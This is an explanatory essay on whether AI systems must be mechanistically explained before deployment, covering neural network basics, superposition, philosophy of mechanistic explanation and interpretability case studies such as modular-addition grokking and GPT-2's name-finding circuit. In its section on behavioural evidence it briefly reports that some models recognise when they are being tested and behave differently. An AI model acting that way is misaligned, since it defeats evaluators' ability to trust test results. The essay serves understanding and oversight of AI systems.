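# Whether AI systems must be fully explained before they are trusted, and how science treats unfinished causal accounts

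## The question and the terms it uses

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a computer program adjusts, example by example, until the network performs a task well. The companies that build these systems can measure how well they perform but cannot give a full causal account of how a large network arrives at a particular answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to supply such accounts by studying the computations inside trained networks. So far, they have explained only fragments of large networks.

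Developers have to decide whether to deploy an AI system, that is, to release it into real use. Some researchers hold that developers should first have a complete account of how it works. Others hold that several separate lines of incomplete evidence can justify relying on a system nobody fully understands, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose action they can only partly explain. Comparing these views requires some idea of what is inside a neural network, what researchers mean by explaining it, and what it could mean to trust a machine.

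### How a network comes to work without anyone knowing how

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces any negative sum with zero. Under this rule, a neuron that receives the numbers 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and 3, has a sum of 4 and passes on 4. If the second weight were −3, the sum would be −2 and the neuron would pass on 0. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input.

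Training is the process that sets the weights. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers choose the number of layers and neurons and start with random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. A training program gives the network a message that a person has already labelled as spam or ordinary mail, then compares its answer with the label and calculates the error as a number. For every weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of messages, errors become rare. Large language models, the networks behind AI assistants, are trained by the same process on a far larger scale. They first learn to predict the next piece of a text, and further rounds of training then favour the kinds of response their developers want.

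No one writes down a method for recognising spam at any point in this process. The engineers choose the examples, the layout and the measure of error, and an enormous number of small adjustments then produces the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers do not need to understand the result, and in almost all cases do not.

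Anyone who holds a trained network's file can read every weight and record every activation, but nothing in the file indicates what a particular weight is for. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a common comparison with a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had readable source code or a programmer who knew what each line was meant to do.

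### Mechanisms, features and circuits

This field takes the word "mechanism" from the philosophy of science. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use the definition given by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, for whom a mechanism performs a function by virtue of its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised. A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour describes these three things and how they produce it. In a toilet cistern, for example, rising water lifts a float, which moves a lever, which closes the inlet valve. The definition includes organisation because the same parts could not regulate the water if they were disconnected.

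Researchers more often treat features, rather than neurons, as the parts of a neural network. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the network that represents something, such as a property of the input. Some features coincide with a single neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that each respond to curved lines at one orientation. Other features are combinations, such as "neuron 3 high and neuron 8 low", which is mathematically a direction in the space of possible activations.

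A feature need not match anything people have a word for. The same network contains neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smoothness on the other, apparently because that contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Researchers also disagree on exactly what a feature is. Barez and colleagues count a pattern as a feature only if it both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour associated with that concept. Sharkey and colleagues think the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

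A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out one task. For example, a neuron in one of InceptionV1's middle layers responds to cars. Its incoming weights give it strong positive input when window features are active in the upper part of an image patch and wheel features are active in the lower part. The window and wheel features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit. Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism. It helps to distinguish the description from the mechanism itself, since a diagram of a circuit can leave out parts that matter.

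Researchers can test whether the wheel features contribute to the car neuron's activation through an intervention, which means changing or removing an internal component to see what happens to the behaviour. Observation alone is not enough, because the wheel features and the car neuron would be active together on photographs of cars even if nothing connected them. A researcher could hold the wheel features at zero while the network processes these photographs. If the car neuron's activation drops, the wheel features contribute to it. If it does not change, either the proposed circuit is wrong or some other route through the network makes up for the loss.

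### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they have several meanings. This makes the network harder to explain. If every neuron had one meaning, the work would be long but straightforward. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. They looked for a subtle quality shared by cats and cars, but concluded that the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the illustration of a neuron in a language model that might respond to city names, date formats, fragments of computer code and proper names.

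Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which can't be distinguished from the weight alone.

The leading proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share them. For example, suppose a layer can pass on only one number, positive or negative, and the next layer has to recover two values from it: how strongly a picture shows a car and how strongly it shows a dog. Training could produce weights that make cars raise the number and dogs lower it. One neuron in the next layer keeps only positive values, which recovers the car. Another reverses the sign before keeping only positive values, which recovers the dog. A car alone at strength 1 gives 1, a dog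 alone at strength 1 gives −1, and both are recovered exactly. A picture with both at strength 1 gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the next layer detects neither.

Researchers call that kind of collision interference. It does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features that share a number then rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two features are stored in one dimension, a readout with the cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas one that can only multiply and add leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unaccounted for.

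A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and these interfere with one another only slightly. Larger layers therefore have much more room for concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests picturing a network with polysemantic neurons as a compressed version of a larger, imaginary network with one concept per neuron. InceptionV1 seems to compress a feature in this way. It forms a fairly pure car neuron in one layer, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs.

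Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough dimensions to give each its own. For example, a car might raise the activity of two neurons, while a dog raises the first and lowers the second. These are two features in two dimensions, and their patterns are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both cars and dogs. Much of the theory also rests on small artificial networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies such networks, treats the basic phenomenon as likely to carry over to real networks and the detailed geometry as far less certain.

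If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a tool for pulling them apart, and the best known is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time. It takes the list of activations from one place in the model, call it h, and turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. From z alone it then has to rebuild the original, giving a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

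‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, weighted by λ, so training favors reconstructing each input from few nonzero entries.

Suppose a language model is processing a French sentence about a dog, and the layer under study has 1,000 activations, most of them nonzero and none with a clear meaning on its own. The autoencoder might rewrite these as a list of 8,000 entries, of which 40 are active. One of the 40 might be an entry that is active on French text, and another an entry that is active wherever a dog comes up. The autoencoder is trained without labels for French or dogs. A researcher, or another AI system, later looks at the inputs on which an entry is most active and proposes a name for it, which is a guess that still needs testing.

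### Behavioural and internal evidence

Behavioural evidence about a system comes from its inputs and outputs. Sources include exam-style benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. The written reasoning that many models now produce before an answer is also behavioural evidence, because it is output and may not match the computation that led to the answer. Behavioural evidence takes little time or money to gather, and it directly concerns what the system does, which is what people care about.

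The weakness of testing is that two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On a test of anglers' photographs, such a model would score as well as one that had learned the shape of a fish. Tests also cover a finite number of cases, so they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot by themselves show that it lacks one. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

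Internal evidence comes from a system's weights or activations. Collecting it requires access that outsiders often lack and can take a great deal of expert time. The evidence varies in strength, and much of it falls well short of a mechanistic explanation, which must describe the parts, their activities and their organisation. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that reads some property off a model's activations, such as whether a statement is false. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not whether or how the network uses it. A probe may still be useful without explaining the mechanism, but an intervention gives better grounds for a causal claim.

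### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates trust, which is an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, and ties both to a "contract", meaning a particular thing the system is supposed to do. On this account, trust is warranted when it results from the system's trustworthiness. A person can therefore have unwarranted trust in a sound system, for example if they rely on an accurate diagnostic program because they like its colours.

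Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so developers and regulators must rely on evidence of it. For a decision about deployment, trust is warranted when the available evidence justifies relying on the system for a stated use at a stated level of risk. The owner of a small shop may have ample grounds for letting a filter sort the shop's mail, because losing one message in a thousand is tolerable. The same test results would not justify using the filter to screen messages to an emergency service.

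A user's confidence in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness. The review *Trust in AI* (2024) cites a case in which a program's interface raised doctors' confidence in the program without significantly improving its accuracy. A fluent but false explanation can have the same effect. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness, a usage that *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) traces to Lee and See. Questionnaires can measure how much people trust a system, but judging whether they should requires examining the system and the evidence for it.

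### Three possible requirements

The most demanding rule for deployment would require a developer to first provide a complete mechanistic explanation of the AI system. The appeal of such a rule is that no danger could stay hidden in an unexplained part of the network. Barez and colleagues describe a research programme with this aim, which they call ambitious interpretability. Its supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in future systems. The rule would need a definition of "complete" and a way to tell when an explanation had met it.

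A narrower requirement is to explain mechanistically only the parts of a system that bear on specified dangers. A regulator might want to know how a model comes to refuse requests for help with weapons, and what could stop it from refusing, but not need an explanation of how it handles French grammar. This would save a lot of work, but someone has to list the dangers beforehand and establish which parts of the network bear on them. If features and circuits overlap as heavily as the superposition hypothesis implies, the relevant parts may be hard to separate from the rest.

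One could also require no mechanistic explanation, only sufficient evidence of other kinds, such as test results, records of earlier use, limits on what the system can do, and monitoring while it runs. Internal evidence could count too, since a developer can use a probe as an alarm without explaining the network around it. This standard depends on what "sufficient" means, and in particular on whether the separate pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason.

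The right requirement may differ between systems. A spam filter makes small mistakes that its users can see and reverse, and a week of ordinary mail is a fair sample of the mail it will sort later. A diagnostic tool's mistakes can kill a patient, but its task is narrow, and doctors can check its diagnoses against biopsies and patients' later outcomes. An autonomous agent, which pursues a goal through many steps of its own, such as running programs or sending messages, will face situations that no tester listed, and its mistakes may take effect before anyone has reviewed them. People therefore have more reason to want an explanation of an agent than of a spam filter, but an agent is also far harder to explain, because the most capable ones run on very large networks and current methods of explanation scale poorly.

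## What makes a mechanistic explanation complete

Philosophers of science have argued since around 2000 about when a mechanistic explanation is complete. Most of their examples come from biology, where researchers understand many mechanisms well even though nobody has described a living cell atom by atom. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, names William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden, Peter Machamer and Stuart Glennan among the philosophers behind this work.

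### How far down an explanation has to go

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism much as Bechtel and Abrahamsen do, but adds that a mechanism runs regularly from starting conditions to an end state. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second, changing its voltage.

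For Machamer and colleagues, a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between the start and the end. They represent a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for an activity. If a biologist can name A and B but cannot say what A does to produce B, an arrow is missing and the explanation is incomplete.

By this standard alone, no explanation would ever be complete, because one can always ask how an activity works. The molecules bind to the receptors because of their shapes and charges, the charges depend on electrons, and so on. Machamer and colleagues answer that explanations "bottom out" in parts and activities that a field accepts as unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists in 1999 usually stopped at molecules, ions and chemical bonds, and rarely went on to quantum physics.

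Machamer and colleagues admit that the level of detail at which explanations stop varies between fields and changes over time, and that no logical argument singles out the right one. This accurately describes how biologists work, but it is a weak guide for someone who has to act on an explanation, since a whole field can stop too early. A better reason to stop is that more detail would not change the answer to the question at hand. The quantum physics of a chemical bond seldom affects anything a molecular biologist wants to predict, but when it does, the explanation has to include it.

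### Gaps and guesses

Explanations with known gaps are common in science. Machamer and colleagues call them mechanism sketches, and their main example is the search for how cells build proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its properties depend on their order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where in the cell the chain forms and what supplies the energy, but not what puts the amino acids in order.

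James Watson, a molecular biologist, filled that gap in 1954. Adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow, he proposed that the molecule RNA has a row of differently shaped holes, that each amino acid fits only one shape, and that neighbouring amino acids then bond together. The proposal was clear and agreed with evidence that RNA took part in the process, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where proteins form, and biologists found that this RNA is very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly. This RNA was therefore unlikely to have enough different holes to order the amino acids of so many different proteins. Researchers later found that a separate molecule, messenger RNA, carries the order, and that small transfer RNAs bring the amino acids and pair with messenger RNA through weak chemical bonds.

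Completeness and truth need separate tests. Watson's proposal supplied the step missing from Zamecnik's diagram, but the proposal was false and the incomplete diagram was largely right. Watson had given a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about without evidence that it does. A reader who judged the two only by their gaps would have preferred Watson's. Machamer and colleagues accept this consequence, since they hold that an explanation can make a phenomenon intelligible even if it is incorrect.

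Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, warns that "filler terms" can hide gaps in a model. These are words that stand in for a part or activity the model doesn't specify. The classic example is the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only repeats that it makes people sleep. Saying that a language model refuses a request because it "detects harmful intent" has the same defect until someone identifies what detects the intent and how that leads to the refusal.

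### How much detail belongs in an explanation

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) requires a good explanation to describe "all and only" the relevant components, activities, properties and features of organisation, as quoted in Baumgartner and Casini's *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025). This is demanding, but it excludes a great deal of irrelevant detail. Critics have often taken mechanists to believe that more detail always makes an explanation better, and Craver's book might seem to support this reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, however, Craver denies that he favours detail for its own sake and accepts that scientists leave things out for good practical reasons.

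Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, restate Craver and David Kaplan's position that a model explains how a system produces a behaviour only if it reveals something about the mechanism inside the system. The model need not reveal everything, and adding a detail makes it more explanatory only if that detail is relevant. On the theory of causation they adopt, a factor is relevant if changing it would change the outcome.

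Which details are relevant depends on the question, as their example of the ideal gas law shows. The law is pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T temperature. Suppose a girl warms a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. If the pressure stays roughly constant, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvins increases its volume by 10 per cent. The law and the hair dryer explain why the balloon popped. Listing every molecule's position would add nothing, because almost any arrangement at 330 kelvins would have filled the same volume. But if the girl asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact in symbols. The answer has to mention molecules, which strike the rubber harder and more often as they speed up.

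In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defended leaving details out of explanations. They argued that biologists often explain a behaviour by how the parts connect and ignore what the parts are made of. In one common arrangement of genes, a first protein starts production of a second, and another gene switches on only when both are present. A short burst of the first protein ends before the second has built up, so the gene stays off, while a long burst switches it on. The arrangement filters out brief signals whichever proteins are involved.

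This argument counts against the view that more detail is always better, but it is consistent with Craver and Kaplan's position. The identity of the proteins is irrelevant to why the cell ignores brief signals, but it is relevant to how brief those signals must be. If the second protein takes ten minutes to build up, the cell will ignore a five-minute signal, and the build-up time depends on that protein's chemistry.

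Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued more radically in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that a model can explain a pattern without accurately describing the mechanism that produces it. Very different fluids flow through a pipe in the same pattern, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. A simple computer model reproduces this pattern with identical particles that hop around a grid and collide according to a few fixed rules, although no real fluid consists of such particles. They held that the model explains the pattern because mathematicians can show that a large class of systems behaves alike at large scales, whatever the small-scale details.

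A mechanist can reply that in both the grid and the fluids, particles affect only their neighbours and collisions conserve momentum. On this view, those shared features are the relevant details, and the mathematics shows that the rest are irrelevant. Batterman and Rice objected to replies of this kind that listing common features does not explain why those features are enough. Their objection is fair for the question they chose, which is why such different fluids flow alike. But an engineer who wants to know why the flow in a particular pipe has slowed still has to find out what is in the pipe.

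These arguments therefore don't refute the idea of relevance, but it is not yet precise. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that more work is needed on a theory of what makes a part relevant to the behaviour of the whole, and on an analysis of what makes a level of explanation the appropriate one.

### The nerve impulse

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the nerve impulse, and philosophers still disagree about whether it was an explanation. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. An impulse is a brief reversal of this voltage that travels along the axon, the cell's long fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley used the giant axon of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They fixed the voltage across the membrane electronically, recorded the current that flowed, and separated the part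 due to sodium from the part due to potassium by changing the sodium in the surrounding water. Their equation for the current through a patch of membrane is:

I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

Here I is the total current and V is the voltage across the membrane. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. C is the membrane's capacitance, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage is changing.

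The second term is the potassium current. VK is the voltage at which the electrical pull on potassium ions balances their tendency to spread out of the cell, so V − VK measures the force that drives them. The constant gK is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, a measure of how easily the ions can pass through it. The number n lies between 0 and 1 and rises slowly as the inside of the cell becomes more positive. The equation raises n to the fourth power, so doubling n from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the conductance 16 times greater.

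The sodium term works the same way but has two such numbers, m and h. As the voltage rises, m increases quickly and h decreases slowly. The last term covers a small leak of other ions.

These terms can be used to follow an impulse from start to finish. A small rise in voltage increases m, so sodium ions flow in, and their positive charge raises the voltage further. Soon h has fallen and n has risen, so sodium stops flowing in and potassium ions flow out, lowering the voltage again.

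To predict how fast an impulse travels, Hodgkin and Huxley added the current that flows along the inside of the axon, which depends on the axon's radius and the resistance of its contents. They then tried different speeds until they found the one at which the calculated voltage returned to rest rather than running off towards infinity. That speed was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the 21.2 they measured in the axon. This is strong evidence for the model, because they had fitted n, m and h to recordings at fixed voltages, without using the speed of any impulse.

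Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that simulations can demonstrate completeness. If a model reproduces the phenomenon from the parts and values it includes, those parts are sufficient. Hodgkin and Huxley's model does well on this test. They suspected that charged particles in the membrane moved when the voltage changed and so let ions through, but they warned that equations of a quite different form might have fitted their recordings equally well, and that the success of their own equations was no evidence for the particles. A successful simulation can therefore show that a model leaves out no important quantities without showing what those quantities stand for.

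They left open how ions cross the membrane. Machamer and colleagues give the later textbook account for sodium. The ions pass through a channel, a protein with a pore. A corkscrew-shaped section of the protein carries positive charges. When the voltage inside the cell rises, it repels these charges and the corkscrew turns, which opens the pore. Other parts of the protein then bend into the pore, and the arrangement of their charges lets sodium through more readily than other ions.

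Craver uses the 1952 model as an example of a model that is useful but doesn't explain, and takes the later discoveries to show what an adequate explanation requires. Levy disagreed in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), arguing that the model deliberately leaves out the molecules and explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events in the membrane.

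Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is why an impulse rises, falls and travels at roughly 20 metres per second. The model explains this through a membrane that stores charge and two currents that start at different times. By Siegel and Craver's standard, it reveals something about the mechanism and is therefore more than a summary of data. The second question is why the membrane lets in more sodium when the voltage rises. Here the model's only answer is that m increases, and m is a filler term with a numerical value. Craver is right about the second question, and Levy has the better case on the first. The model was a mechanism sketch with a clearly marked gap, and physiologists could use it to make good predictions before anyone had filled that gap.

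### Why the weights are not an explanation

Hodgkin and Huxley could describe what the whole membrane did without knowing the parts that produced it. Researchers who study neural networks have the opposite problem, because anyone with a network's file already has the lowest level in full. The weights and the layout of the layers determine every multiplication and addition between the input and the scores the network gives to its possible answers, so no causal step is missing. If an explanation only had to be free of gaps to be complete, a developer could satisfy the strictest rule for deployment by supplying the weights.

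A printout of every calculation a language model performs would be useless to a regulator who wants to know why the model refuses to help with weapons and what could stop it from refusing. For a model with a billion weights, the printout for one word of a refusal could run to around a billion multiplications. It would be correct, but nobody could tell from reading it what the model would do if the user phrased the request differently. Finding out would require running the calculation again with the new wording, which is another behavioural test.

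Neuroscientists who simulate brains face a similar difficulty. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that their models have to simplify, because a model as complex as the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain itself, a problem known as Bonini's paradox. A network's weights are an extreme case because they don't simplify the network at all, so explaining it still requires a shorter description that answers a question.

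A short description can also be too general to help. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the scheme of Machamer and colleagues to an image-recognition network. The starting conditions are the weights and an image. In the intermediate stages, small filters slide across the image and detect patterns such as edges, negative values become zero, and later layers combine the results into more complex shapes. The process ends with a probability for each category. This account is accurate and easy to follow, but it applies equally well to a network that sorts cats from dogs and one that looks for tumours, so it cannot explain why either gave a particular answer.

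The useful explanations lie somewhere between these extremes. Rabiza recommends looking for them with methods that philosophers have described in biology. Researchers divide a task into smaller operations, find the components that carry out each one, and may then build a model from these pieces to see how they work together. He also holds that practical considerations and the interests of the people who need the explanation determine where it should stop.

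A network may therefore have several good explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They discuss feature splitting, a difficulty with sparse autoencoders in which the number of features researchers find depends on the settings they choose. One autoencoder might find a single feature for dogs, while a larger one finds separate features for terriers and poodles. Researchers often take this as a sign that they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

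This is convincing when the divisions are compatible, as the dog and terrier features are, but it does not make every useful account acceptable. If one group claims that a refusal depends on a certain component and another denies it, they cannot both be right, and intervening on that component could show which one is.

Williams and colleagues also point out that the search for a mechanism begins with a phenomenon to explain, which researchers usually identify by studying behaviour. Researchers therefore could not complete the instruction "explain this network" without first specifying a phenomenon. They can aim to explain completely why a model refuses a certain type of request, but an AI assistant has no fixed list of behaviours, and a list drawn up before release will omit those that nobody has noticed. Requiring researchers to explain only the behaviours that bear on specified dangers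 would at least give them a task they could finish.

A short explanation leaves out most of the network, so anyone who relies on it assumes that the omitted parts make little difference to the behaviour being explained. Batterman and Rice could cite mathematical results to support a similar assumption about the fluids in their example. Researchers who study networks usually have to test it by experiment, comparing what the proposed circuit does alone with what the whole network does.

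## How much of a neural network has been explained

Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely and some narrow behaviours of larger ones fairly well, but they have explained far less of the models that companies sell. No single percentage summarizes this work, because some researchers measure how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces, while others count the prompts or neurons they can explain.

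### A network that does clock arithmetic

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, is still a standard example of a nearly complete explanation of a neural network. The small network it studies performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In this network p was 113, a prime number.

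The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers combine layers of neurons with attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another. This one had a single layer and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised the answers to those pairs. Much later in training it began to get the other pairs right, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what it had learned.

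They found that the network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle A = 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The number b becomes the angle B = 2πkb/p in the same way. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two angles, using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

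sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The final step gives every possible answer c a score. If C is the angle 2πkc/p, then:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

For a given c, cos C and sin C are the same whatever a and b are, so the network can hold them as fixed weights, and this step needs only multiplication by weights and addition. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results. Leaving out the different weight it gives to each frequency, the score is:

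score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For every k, this happens when a + b − c is a multiple of p, meaning that c is the correct remainder. The network does not need to divide, because going once round the circle returns to the same point.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. With k = 1, the score for each c is cos(2π(8 − c)/7), and at c = 1 the angle is one full turn. The table gives the scores for k = 1 alone and for three frequencies added together.

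| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers come close. With p = 113, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, but they all score the right answer highest, so adding their scores widens its lead. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

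The evidence for this explanation is strong. The formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform worse, while removing the frequencies outside the formula did no harm.

The identities require the network to multiply cosines, which its neurons cannot do directly. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs resemble the required products but did not explain how the neurons produce them. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for networks that use a variant of the method. Each neuron responds most strongly at a different angle, and the weighted sum of all their outputs approximates an integral whose value is the cosine the network needs.

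### From an explanation to a proof

A good explanation should let people predict how a network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this by using explanations to prove statements about accuracy. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list of numbers from 0 to 63.

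If each number can take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works. But each extra number multiplies the work by 64, and there are more than 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten.

Understanding how these networks work makes a shorter proof possible. They pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output, so a proof can cover whole groups of lists at once instead of checking each one. For each possible largest number, calculating how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away in the worst case shows whether the network would still be certain to output the largest. The result is a lower bound on accuracy, a guarantee that the network is right on at least a certain share of lists.

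Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, because they replaced exact calculations with worst cases. A loose bound might guarantee only 80 per cent accuracy for a network that is right 99 per cent of the time. A more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. This offers an unusually objective measure of an explanation, since a vague or mistaken one will not yield a short proof with a tight bound.

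The main obstacle was "structureless errors", small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8, and ten leftover terms can each shift the result by anything between −0.1 and 0.1. If the terms vary independently, they will usually add up to about 0.2 or less, and the network will almost always be right. Without more information about the terms, a proof must allow for all ten shifting the result the wrong way at once, by a total of 1. That is more than the lead, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. Large networks have many layers in which such errors can build up.

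A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. "The output is the largest number in the list" is exact, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless reply to a user, so proofs of this kind could currently cover only small parts of what a language model does.

### Finding the right name in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied a general language model rather than a network built for one task. They examined how the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The likely next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

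The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In rough outline, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John". The last group, called name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues measured performance, F, as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The full model, M, averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. A gap of that size would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". To test the circuit, C, alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing other names. They then applied three criteria.

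Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M), so that the circuit alone does about as well as the whole model. Completeness requires the two to stay close when the same components are removed from both, so F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K) for every set K of components in the circuit. Minimality requires that, for each component v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v after K has been removed clearly changes the circuit's performance.

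An imaginary model with two heads, X and Y, shows why faithfulness, completeness and minimality are all needed. The model scores 3 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. A circuit containing only X also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing X from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit's score to 0 while the model still scores 3 using Y. Adding Y to the circuit fixes this, but X then looks superfluous because removing it alone doesn't change the score. The minimality test handles this by first removing a set of other heads, K, which here is just Y. Removing X then lowers the score from 3 to 0, so X belongs in the circuit.

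GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads took over much of their work. The circuit did fairly well on faithfulness, keeping 87 per cent of the full model's score. It did less well on completeness, because a targeted search found some sets K whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The tests also left the model's layers of neurons in place.

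For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, completeness is often the most important of the three. A faithful circuit for refusing dangerous requests could describe how the model refuses under normal conditions but miss a second route that starts to matter once the first fails.

### Models that are built to be explained

GPT-2 is hard to explain partly because almost every component connects to almost every other. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove this difficulty by training small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for researchers to follow.

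The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens (words or parts of words). For each task, an automatic procedure deleted as much of the model as it could while keeping performance at a set level. When sparse and ordinary models had equal overall ability, the circuits left in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

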